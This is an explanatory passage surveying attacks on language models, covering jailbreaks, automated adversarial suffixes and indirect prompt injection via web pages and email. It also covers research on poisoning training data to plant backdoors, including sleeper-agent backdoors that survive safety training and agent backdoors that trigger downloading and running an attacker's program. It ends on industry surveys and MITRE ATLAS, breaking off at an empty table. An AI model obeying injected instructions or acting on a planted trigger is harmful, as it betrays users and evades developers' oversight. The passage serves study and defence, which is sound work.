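To find them, the researchers used the gradient. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, e. If a token with the numbers e′ took its place, the loss L would change by roughly

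(e′ − e) · ∇L

This estimate is reliable only for small changes, and swapping one word for another is usually a large change. The attacker can therefore use the gradient to choose candidate words, but still has to test them.

Some of the attacked models judged whether one sentence implied a second, contradicted it or did neither. On pairs where the first sentence did imply the second, adding one word to the second sentence cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. Words found using two models worked just as well on a third.

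The attacks worked because some words in the training data appeared mostly in pairs labelled as contradictions, and the models had learned to rely on them. Wallace and colleagues could find attack words just by counting how often words appeared with that label. Adding any one of three words strongly associated with contradictions reduced one model's accuracy on the same pairs to below 4%. Spammers had similarly used words common in legitimate email to get past filters.

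They also attacked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that had no safety training to overcome. Six tokens made its smallest version write explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples, and the same tokens worked 58% of the time on a version three times as large.

### Getting past safety training

Developers train newer models to refuse harmful requests. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, users were sharing jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer such requests anyway. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work.

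Safety training can fail because a model's training objectives compete. The model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a request where refusing would go against the first two. Safety training can also fail because it covers far less than pretraining does, so a model can understand requests written in forms it never learned to refuse.

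Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They used 32 requests, based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests, that the companies had specifically tried to make their models refuse. They counted any on-topic answer as a success, accurate or not. Attacks based on the two ideas succeeded on all 32 requests, and on more than 96% when they included a larger set. As a check, they reversed the instructions in one attack, and it no longer worked on any request.

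"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (2023) argued that making models larger would not solve the problem. Safety would still conflict with a model's other training objectives, and a larger model might learn even more skills that safety training does not cover. The paper called for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a simpler filter cannot block a request that only the model can understand.

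Jailbreaks differ from most adversarial examples in that the model may interpret the request correctly. They are also often readable, and one jailbreak can work for many requests.

### Why images bring back the easier attack

People wrote most early jailbreaks by hand, because automated attacks on text worked badly. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested whether the models were robust or the attacks were weak. They tried huge numbers of token sequences on GPT-2 until they found some that made it produce a very unlikely word, then checked whether automated attacks could find any sequence with the same effect. The best attack succeeded in 11.1% of tests, and in only 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. If such an attack failed, that was therefore little evidence that a model was safe.

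Searching for an adversarial input is difficult because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens, and an attacker cannot move gradually from one to another.

Multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text, are easier to attack through the pictures. They convert a picture into lists of numbers like those for tokens, and an attacker can compute the gradient from the model's answer back to the pixels. The attacker then changes each pixel slightly in the direction that most helps the attack, as with the panda photograph. Carlini and colleagues used projected gradient descent, the standard attack on image classifiers, against four open multimodal models. The attack made all four produce the chosen toxic text every time, with only small changes to the picture.

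They conjectured that a better attack would work on text alone, and Zou, Wang and colleagues showed this the next month in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Their search was more thorough and found text that could be added to many different requests. It got Vicuna, an open model, to comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests. The added text also worked on commercial models, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. Zou and colleagues suggested that it worked best on OpenAI's models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. If so, Vicuna served as a substitute model, like the ones Papernot's group had trained on the answers of online image classifiers.

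### Instructions hidden in documents

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described an attack on honest users, which it called indirect prompt injection. The attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or other document and waits for a model to read them while doing a task for someone else.

The attack works because a language model receives both the user's request and the document as text, and may follow instructions in either. Greshake and colleagues compared letting a model read untrusted text to running an untrusted program. They showed that text on a web page could influence Microsoft's Bing Chat even when the user could not see the text. They also attacked code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4, and warned that an assistant able to read and send email could spread malicious instructions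 from one user to the next.

Success is easier to define for prompt injection than for jailbreaks, since a researcher can check whether the agent sent an email it should not have. Prompt injection has still been difficult to defend against. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) described adaptive attacks that got past 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of them more than 90% of the time.

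### The case that there is no progress

In the position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Rando and colleagues argue that researchers have moved from a problem they could not solve, defending against small changes to images, to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

The problems are harder to define because people disagree about what is harmful and because almost any input is allowed. What should count as an attack is also unclear. Asking a model to repeat a harmful passage produces harmful text but reveals no new weakness. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model, which nobody would have considered an interesting attack on an image classifier, since anyone can retrain one to be inaccurate.

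Jailbreaks are harder to solve than earlier adversarial examples because no loss function measures harm. Attackers optimise a stand-in, such as the probability that the answer starts by agreeing to help, and skilled people still find better attacks than programs do. Defenders have similar trouble because adversarial training and randomised smoothing both depend on a defined set of permitted changes to the input, which jailbreaks do not have.

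Evaluation is harder too. A model that refuses everything is safe but useless, so researchers must also test whether a defended model still does well on thousands of other tasks. Companies update commercial models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. Schwinn and colleagues add that researchers could check a test of an image classifier by running an attack with no limit on how much it changes the input, but this check no longer works for language models. Automated attacks on language models often fail even without limits, so a failure does not show whether the test or the attack is at fault.

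Researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with people, using 6,642 answers that one automated judge had already called harmful. People rated 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) Four other automated judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip.

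Judges look less accurate on this sample than they would on all answers, because it leaves out the obvious refusals that they get right. But it contains the answers that determine an attack's reported success rate. Judges' errors distort that rate most for attacks that try thousands of variations and keep the answer rated most harmful. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, 10,000 harmless answers will produce about ten false successes.

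### Four replies

Rando and colleagues consider four opposing views, including the view that the work is harder because researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real security. They accept that showing a real danger is valuable even when nobody can measure it exactly. But for work meant to advance scientific understanding, they recommend small, well-defined problems, since researchers who cannot solve those have little hope of solving vaguer ones. Schwinn and colleagues similarly suggest testing one kind of harm at a time, on models that anyone can download.

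Another view is that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than adversarial images. A classifier must answer "guacamole" for some pictures and not others, whereas a language model should never give instructions for making explosives. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, by Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues, reports that Eric Wong of the University of Pennsylvania presented evidence for this at a seminar in November 2025. Wong argued that a determined attacker can make such questions indistinguishable from ordinary ones.

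Rando and colleagues think newer models may be harder to attack in general, but say this reflects more progress against typical attacks than against the worst ones. The evidence is mixed. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen, all now out of date. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more robust overall than GPT-3.5, but one update to GPT-3.5 made it better at resisting jailbreaks and worse at classifying altered text. The Llama 3 models did badly on every kind of test.

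Even a clear improvement on published tests would be hard to interpret because, as Günnemann and colleagues note, a new model may be less vulnerable or its developer may have trained it on those tests. They recommend tests whose content keeps changing and systems designed to be secure from the start.

The remaining view is that layers of safeguards around a model may reduce failures enough, even if the model itself stays vulnerable. The best evidence for this comes from classifiers that companies run alongside their models.

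### Classifiers that guard a model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic system in which one classifier checks what the user sends and another checks what the model writes. Both learn from examples generated from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The system is meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer many forbidden questions. People spent thousands of hours trying to break it.

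The grading instructions for its tests list the topics a full answer to each question should cover, instead of defining harm in general. An answer counts only if it covers enough of those topics, and graders also consider whether it gives concrete steps and shows technical understanding. This is much closer to the well-defined problem that Rando and colleagues ask for. The number of hours attackers spend also gives a rough measure of effort, which is useful when no limit on the input makes sense.

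*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version, which includes classifiers that evaluate a request and its answer together and probes that check the model's internal activity for signs of forbidden content. Anthropic also monitored its classifiers on real traffic. Paid attackers recruited through the security company HackerOne tested the system, and British and American government institutes and the research group FAR.AI tested various versions.

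Research on image classifiers rarely made this kind of progress. In 2023 Zou and colleagues noted that developers almost never used the best defences for image classifiers, partly because those defences required more computation and reduced accuracy. A safeguard that a company can afford to run, and that takes skilled people a long time to break, will stop many people who try to misuse a model.

The tests do not show that the classifiers solve the worst-case problem. The classifiers are themselves learned models that read text chosen by an attacker, so they may have their own adversarial examples. Outsiders also cannot fully repeat the tests, because the system is private and changes over time. Rando and colleagues worry that secrecy and complexity prevent rigorous study, but they accept that layered safeguards have clearly protected users. Their paper's title is therefore too sweeping as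 a description of practical safety. Their narrower claim, that security against the strongest attacks has barely improved, fits the evidence better.

### Carlini's warning to alignment researchers

Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of the position paper, had already warned researchers working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he said that his field had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem.

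One of Carlini's examples was a defence for image classifiers from a leading security conference. The classifier was right on 92% of ordinary images, and the paper's own attack raised its accuracy to 100% on a sample. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%. He also showed that the best results on CIFAR-10 had levelled off after 2020, so the problem was not limited to careless papers.

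Carlini thinks adversarial examples matter for alignment even when nobody is attacking the model. If someone trying to make a model deceive its users cannot do it, the model is unlikely to deceive them by chance, so attacks are a good way to estimate the worst case. He advised alignment researchers to avoid any problem that requires solving adversarial examples, because "you're going to lose."

In the discussion afterwards, Adam Gleave, one of the researchers who had beaten KataGo, asked whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini thought it might, because an attacker has far fewer inputs to choose from. But he expected it to be much harder to tell whether a defence worked. He said he could test a defence for image classifiers in two days, but did not think anyone knew how to do the same for a language model.

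## Poisoned training text for language models, 2021–2026

A language model first learns from a vast body of text, mostly collected from the web (pretraining). It then learns from smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples that turn it into an assistant or agent (post-training). An attacker may be able to add text at either stage. How serious this is depends on how much text the attack requires and whether later training removes its effect.

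*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor in a language model. Someone trains a small model to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker adds training examples in which an odd phrase, "Quartz ledger", comes before the question and the answer agrees with the user's suggestion. When a user suggests that Quito is the capital of Peru, the trained model still answers Lima, but it answers Quito if the phrase comes before the question.

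Early experiments mostly poisoned the smaller datasets, and a few dozen examples were often enough. In 2021 Eric Wallace and colleagues used 50 poisoned examples to make a model that judges tone lean towards "positive" whenever a text mentioned James Bond. None of the examples contained his name. In 2023 Alexander Wan and colleagues needed about 100 examples to give chosen words a negative meaning in Google's language model T5, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) recount in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

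In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into models from Anthropic's Claude family and found that standard safety training did not remove them. The backdoors were most persistent in larger models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. But the researchers controlled the training, so their result is weak evidence of what an outsider could do by posting text online.

Also in 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of several models. A backdoor that made the models write gibberish survived post-training, but one that made them comply with harmful requests mostly did not. If attacks do need 0.1% of the text, large models are well protected by their size, since poisoning a model trained on 260 billion tokens would require 260 million tokens.

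### What 250 documents can do

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested whether attackers need to poison a fixed percentage of the training text. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a widely used ratio, so larger models trained on more text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained each combination three times.

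The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. They judged that a rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by over 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the same 250 documents worked on both. A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so the total was

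250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens in the largest dataset and 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens the smallest model normally trained on. If success depended on the percentage, the attack should have been much weaker on the largest model.

Souly and colleagues then varied the percentage of poison directly, from 0.1% to 5%. They trained a half-pretrained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, to switch from English to German after a trigger. Whatever the rate, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. The model needed more of them to learn the switch when many were in the same batch, perhaps because it has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poison.

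The pattern was similar in post-training, where the backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. The researchers summarised their results with a formula,

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, an attacker who wants to keep the same success rate while the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples has to add only three or four poisoned ones. A search program picked the formula, and others would fit the data about as well, so it is best read as a description of this range. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports a comparable number for a different kind of trigger, the length of the input. There, 90 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 91%.

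The pretraining result has important limits. Writing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, of little use to an attacker who wants to do more than make a model unreliable. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training.

They did test this for the German backdoor, by training the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. The backdoor almost disappeared in Pythia. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned during post-training, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. This test favoured the defender, though, because the new examples taught the exact opposite of the planted behaviour.

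### Is the number really constant?

A model can have low average error and still fail every time a trigger appears, because the trigger hardly ever occurs in ordinary text. The malicious-noise bound of Kearns and Li depends on the share of bad examples, but it concerns a learner's error over all inputs. An attack that needs only a constant number of poisoned documents therefore need not conflict with it.

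Two theoretical papers from September 2026 help to test the claim. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analysed a model simple enough to solve exactly, a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The attacker takes a share π of the points in one class, shifts them by a trigger of strength α and gives them the wrong label. Seddik and Seddik asked how large α must be for the attack to work as π shrinks.

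If the neuron can use only fixed features, the necessary strength grows as

α ∝ π^(−1/2)

If it can learn a new feature, the poison teaches it to detect the trigger, and the strength grows more slowly:

α ∝ π^(−1/4)

When a model learns its features, cutting the share of poison to a hundredth requires a trigger about 3.2 times as strong, compared with 10 times when the features are fixed. Experiments on three sets of small images roughly matched the formulas behind both figures. Real neural networks learn their features, so this result helps explain why so little poison can be enough.

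Seddik and Seddik's result does not predict a constant number of poisoned documents, although they present it as the theoretical counterpart of Souly and colleagues' finding. If an attacker keeps 250 poisoned documents while the clean text grows 20-fold, the share of poison falls 20-fold, and by the formula the trigger has to become about 2.1 times as strong. With an unchanged trigger, the attack should get weaker and eventually fail, but Souly and colleagues saw no such decline.

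The formula has no term for model size, which could explain the difference. Souly and colleagues' models grew along with their datasets, and larger models tend to learn from fewer examples. At the model sizes where they varied the amount of training text separately, it varied only fourfold. The formula would then require a trigger just 1.4 times as strong, a change that might go unnoticed if the attack was already stronger than necessary. The theory's setting is also very different from language model training. The smallest share of poison in Seddik and Seddik's main experiments was 1%, more than 6,000 times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest model.

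Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how much poison worsens a model's predictions on clean text. They found that the relative increase in perplexity roughly follows

increase = C · r^a

where r is the share of poisoned text and C and a are constants fitted to the data. If the loss changes smoothly with the amount of poison, a should be 2, but the fitted values were not whole numbers. In a simplified model that they could solve, a depends on how much data there is compared with the number of dimensions. In one case it is 1 with ample data and 0.5 otherwise. Diluting the poison 100-fold would then reduce the damage 100-fold with ample data, but only 10-fold without it.

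Halder and colleagues did not measure backdoors, so their theory can neither confirm nor refute the claim that a backdoor takes a constant number of poisoned documents. The two are compatible, because general damage can depend on the share of poisoned text while a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents. That would help an attacker, since the same 250 documents would leave less trace in ordinary performance as the amount of clean text grows. But the theory also gives reason to be cautious about extrapolating, because the exponent changes from one regime to another.

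"Near-constant" is therefore a fair description of the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights. Neither theory shows that this number would stay the same for the much larger models that companies sell.

### Getting comments into the training data

Souly and colleagues added the poisoned text to the training data themselves. An outside attacker has to get it in through the web, for example by buying expired domains or timing edits to Wikipedia. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examined a much more common way in, the comment sections of ordinary websites.

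Researchers introduced HalfLife, a method for estimating the chance that text placed on a webpage ends up in a training set. It multiplies the chances that the text passes each step. The researchers took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most open training sets. To avoid harming real websites, they replaced existing comments in the stored copies with their own short texts. They then ran the copies through the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open training set.

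| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment is still there after text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters | 5.5% |

The chance of passing all three is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The filters removed most of the pages after the comment was in place. Simple rules about things like length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, a check for English let through 40.4% of those, and a quality filter let through 47.1% of the rest, so about 5.5% passed all three. None of these filters is designed to detect poison, and pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%.

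An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the training set. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. The figure overstates the number of comments because it includes pages with no comment section. The same calculation would give about 6,300 if the attacker tried only pages with comment sections.

Other assumptions favour the attacker. The estimate counts every comment section as open, though many sites require an account, filter spam or have moderators. More importantly, the figure of 250 comes from documents that averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas the comments averaged 37.5 words. At that length, 250 comments would contain only about 3% as much poison as 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents, and nobody has shown that 250 comments are enough to plant a backdoor.

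HalfLife ruled out advertisements as another way to place text on many websites at once. Websites usually load advertisements with a script after the page opens. Common Crawl saves the page without running scripts, so its copy contains an empty space where the advertisement would be.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages and produce millions of articles a year. Because the sites attract few human readers, the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit organisation, suggested in early 2025 that the network's operators were trying to influence language models.

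Researchers disagree about whether the Pravda network succeeds in getting chatbots to repeat its claims. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten chatbots about false claims the network had spread and reported that they repeated the claims 33% of the time. In August Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that 5% of answers from four chatbots repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. They argued that chatbots refer to these sites mainly on obscure questions that few reliable sources cover.

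The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. Neither result shows that the network has poisoned any training data, because many chatbots search the web while composing an answer and may repeat a claim they just found there but never trained on. That is closer to prompt injection than to poisoning, and blocking the sites from search results would stop it. Showing an effect on training would require testing the models with search turned off, and preferably comparing them with models trained without the sites.

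### Backdoors that reach an agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned pretraining text could make an agent act harmfully after clean post-training. They pretrained models of three sizes, each on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of the text poisoned. They then turned the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. Post-training had three stages: imitating good examples (supervised fine-tuning), learning which of two answers people prefer (preference training), and practising tasks that a program can check (reinforcement learning).

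A successful attack makes the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker. The researchers compared two kinds of trigger: ordinary text that a user's own request might contain, and a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The table gives the success rates after all three stages.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
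|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

To calculate these percentages, Hu and colleagues ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted a success if it issued the command at least once. They reason that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. But the chance of success in a single encounter may be much lower than the percentages in the table. If each attempt had an 8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts would be about 93%.

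Post-training did little to remove the backdoor. For the largest model with the ordinary trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate had been low after pretraining, apparently because the model had not yet learned the format agents receive tasks in.

Normal testing would not have revealed the poisoning. On a standard set of tasks without the trigger, the poisoned agents never issued the command. On general benchmarks, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

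This attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training text, compared with Souly and colleagues' 250. The researchers also tried smaller amounts with the rare trigger on the largest model. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the success rate fell from 20.0% to 1.4%, though each amount was tested in only one training run.

The type of poison also mattered. The table gives results for the more effective of two designs, and the other reached only 3.2% on the largest model with the ordinary trigger. An estimate of how many documents an attacker needs therefore applies only to a particular behaviour, trigger and type of document. Because every model trained on the same amount of text, the experiment cannot show whether the number or the percentage of poisoned documents matters more.

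### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

Graf and colleagues also trained models on poisoned text, and their results seem to contradict Hu and colleagues'. Their poison favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and they measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to the favourable text than to the same text with the names swapped. At a poison rate of 0.1%, pretraining shifted this preference by 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size. After post-training, the smallest model kept 40% of the shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

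| | Graf and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | Preferring one company | Issuing a harmful command |
| Trigger | None | Ordinary text or a rare string |
| Model size | 65 million to 1.3 billion weights | 0.6 to 4 billion weights |
| Pretraining text | About 40 tokens per weight | 100 billion tokens at every size |
| Measure | Average shift in preference | At least one success in 32 attempts |
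| Effect left in larger models | Less | More |

The amount of poison does not explain the difference. Graf and colleagues trained their largest model on 20 times as much text as their smallest, with the same percentage poisoned, so its training text contained 20 times as much poison. If more poison made the effect last longer, more of the effect should have remained in the largest model. Hu and colleagues used the same amount of poison for every model, so extra poison does not explain their trend either.

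The trigger is a more likely explanation. Post-training uses conversations and tasks that can change how a model answers ordinary questions about aircraft makers. They do not contain the attacker's trigger, so they provide little training signal to change the model's response to it. A larger model may be better at learning the new behavior while keeping its response to a rare trigger.

The different measures also widen the gap between the results. A weak tendency hardly changes an average, but it can easily show up at least once in 32 attempts. The decline in Graf and colleagues' models is less clear at lower poison rates. At 0.001%, the shift that remained after post-training was between 1.5 and 4.2 points at all five model sizes, with no obvious trend. The experiment covered only three pairs of companies.

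The two studies therefore do not contradict each other, but neither shows how size affects poisoning in general. To find out, researchers would have to plant both behaviours in the same models, with and without a trigger, and measure them the same way. For backdoors with triggers, the evidence so far suggests that larger models are more vulnerable. Hubinger and colleagues found the same in a different setting.

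### Poison in several stages of post-training

Developers often get post-training examples from outside suppliers, who may differ from stage to stage. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, examined what happens when more than one stage contains poison. They tested four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, using a trigger that made the models comply with harmful requests.

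Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in the supervised fine-tuning set, or 2%, gave the backdoor a success rate of over 90%. Clean preference training then reduced that rate to almost zero, so a developer who tested the finished model would conclude that the backdoor was gone.

It was only inactive. The researchers used the smallest model to compare different ways of dividing the poison between fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, a common method of preference training.

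| Poisoned refusals in fine-tuning | Poisoned preference pairs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals has no effect by itself after clean preference training, but it makes a later attack easier. Sanderson and colleagues say that splitting the poison between the two stages works better than putting the same amount into one. This comparison is a little loose, because the percentages refer to two different datasets, so equal percentages may not mean equal numbers of examples. The advantage over poisoning only the preference data is also small.

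The effect was stronger with an older method, in which a separate reward model learns people's preferences and then scores the language model's answers during reinforcement learning. Poisoning only 5% of the preferences or only the fine-tuning data achieved almost nothing, but poisoning both worked on the larger models, though not on the smallest. Testing the data for each stage separately would have missed the combined effect.

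Clean preference training almost completely removed Sanderson and colleagues' fine-tuning backdoor but hardly affected Hu and colleagues' backdoor. Both groups used preferences from the same public collection for training models to avoid harmful answers. The collection covers the kind of harmful answer that Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor produced, but not the routine computer tasks during which Hu and colleagues' backdoor appeared.

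Post-training seems to remove a planted behaviour most reliably when it happens to train against that behaviour. Several earlier results fit this explanation. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, post-training mostly removed the backdoor that caused harmful answers and left the one that caused gibberish. The German backdoor faded when Souly and colleagues trained models to answer in English. A developer who does not know what the attacker planted cannot count on post-training to train against it.

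### Filtering, rewriting and retraining

Developers can try to remove poison before training. The Dolma 3 filters discarded about 94% of the pages with planted comments, but they discarded nearly as many pages with ordinary comments. Such filtering therefore forces an attacker to post more but does little to separate poison from normal text. A filter designed to find poison would also have to be extremely thorough, since if an attacker placed 2,500 documents and the filter caught 90% of them, 250 would remain.

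Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed poison meant to make a model produce gibberish or repeat instructions, because rewriting tends to drop strings of nonsense. But about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies survived, because a rewriting model is supposed to preserve what a page says and cannot easily distinguish planted opinions from real ones.

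They also suggest removing comments when extracting text, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Either would make comment poisoning harder but would also lose a lot of genuine discussion. They did not test how well either would work.

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Clean pretraining weakened the German backdoor more slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. But Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived all three stages of clean post-training.

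A developer who suspects a backdoor can try to work out its trigger. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using triggers that follow a rule, such as a certain writing style, instead of a fixed phrase. The results matched the proof described earlier, which shows that a defender with as many examples as the attacker can recover the rule.

In most of these tests the defender's examples had correct labels, which a real defender may not have. When an existing search method supplied the labels, the defender needed more examples, and the number of additional examples grew with the complexity of the rule.

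For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each command before it runs, limiting what the agent is allowed to do, and asking a person to approve risky actions. These safeguards do not require anyone to find the poison or the trigger, because the attack succeeds only if the harmful command runs. The researchers did not test these measures against their own backdoor.

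## How companies, standards bodies and lawmakers received the warnings, 2018–2026

In February 2020 Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft published *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, based on interviews with 28 organisations about whether they protected their models from attack. At each organisation they spoke to whoever built the models and whoever handled security. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, three secured their machine learning systems and 22 said they lacked the right tools and wanted guidance. The paper's introduction gives the number lacking tools as 25 of 28, perhaps by including the three government bodies that gave no usable answer. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of the attacks, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

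The researchers also went through a list of eleven attacks and asked which one would affect the organisation most.

| Attack | Votes |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Stealing the model | 6 |
| Model inversion | 4 |
| Backdoored model | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
| Five others, including physical adversarial examples | 0 |

Poisoning clearly received the most votes, although the votes add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations. Kumar and colleagues suggest that Tay's notoriety was the reason, and one financial company said it feared a similar attack on its recommendations. If they are right, the most common worry came partly from an incident that may not have been poisoning. Physical attacks may have received no votes because the organisations did not make products such as cars or drones.

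Many interviewees thought someone else had already dealt with the problem. Security analysts expected free software libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch to be secure against these attacks because large companies had released them. Customers of hosted services expected the provider to supply robust models. But a library runs only the training its user specifies, and an image classifier trained with standard methods has almost no resistance to adversarial examples.

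The sample included no startups, and ten of the 28 organisations worked in cybersecurity. Organisations with less reason to think about attackers were probably even less prepared.

### Later surveys

In 2021 Franziska Boenisch and colleagues published a study of 72 machine learning practitioners. Almost two-thirds rated security as important or very important, but 24% had heard of none of the common attacks on the researchers' list, as *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) recounts. Boenisch and colleagues concluded that practitioners put making the system work ahead of security.

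Lukas Bieringer and colleagues found that people at small companies often could not distinguish attacks on a model from ordinary computer security problems. This makes survey answers hard to interpret, since someone who has secured the server may believe the model is secure too. Jaron Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners and found that few had come across the attacks or the tools for testing models against them.

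*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reviews both studies and reports the researchers' own survey. In that survey, professionals with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. This would fit the earlier interviews, but the researchers tested six such relationships with only 12 participants, so one or two could easily look significant by chance.

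The surveys all found that companies and researchers worried about different things. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* notes that most research on attacks concerns evasion, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft. Most of the survey interviews took place before companies began giving language models access to email, files and code, so they are a poor guide to what companies do in late 2026.

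### A catalogue of attacks

Kumar and colleagues asked for a shared catalogue of attacks on machine learning. Security teams already had one for ordinary software, called ATT&CK, which the research organisation MITRE maintains. According to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training site CyberDefenders, the equivalent for machine learning began in 2020 and took the name ATLAS in 2021.

ATLAS divides an attack into tactics, which are the attacker's intermediate goals, such as getting into a system or taking data out. Under each tactic it lists techniques, such as "Poison Training Data" and "Evade AI Model". It also lists defences and includes case studies that describe attacks step by step.

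Experiments in research papers often assume that the attacker already has the model or can send it unlimited queries. ATLAS case studies also describe how the attacker got that access and what they gained. In one from 2020, Microsoft's security testers attacked an internal model that decided who could use the company's cloud computers. They queried the model until they could build a copy, searched the copy for inputs it got wrong, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. Papernot's group had used the same method against online image classifiers, but in this case the wrong answers gave the attackers something of value.

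Microsoft's test was an exercise, and so are many other entries in ATLAS. MITRE (2024) describes its case studies as based on real attacks or realistic exercises, though training companies tend to call them all "real-world". Since September 2025, MITRE has labeled each technique by the strength of the evidence behind it. The table's first two columns follow MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and the third gives an attack that seems to qualify.

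| Label | Evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
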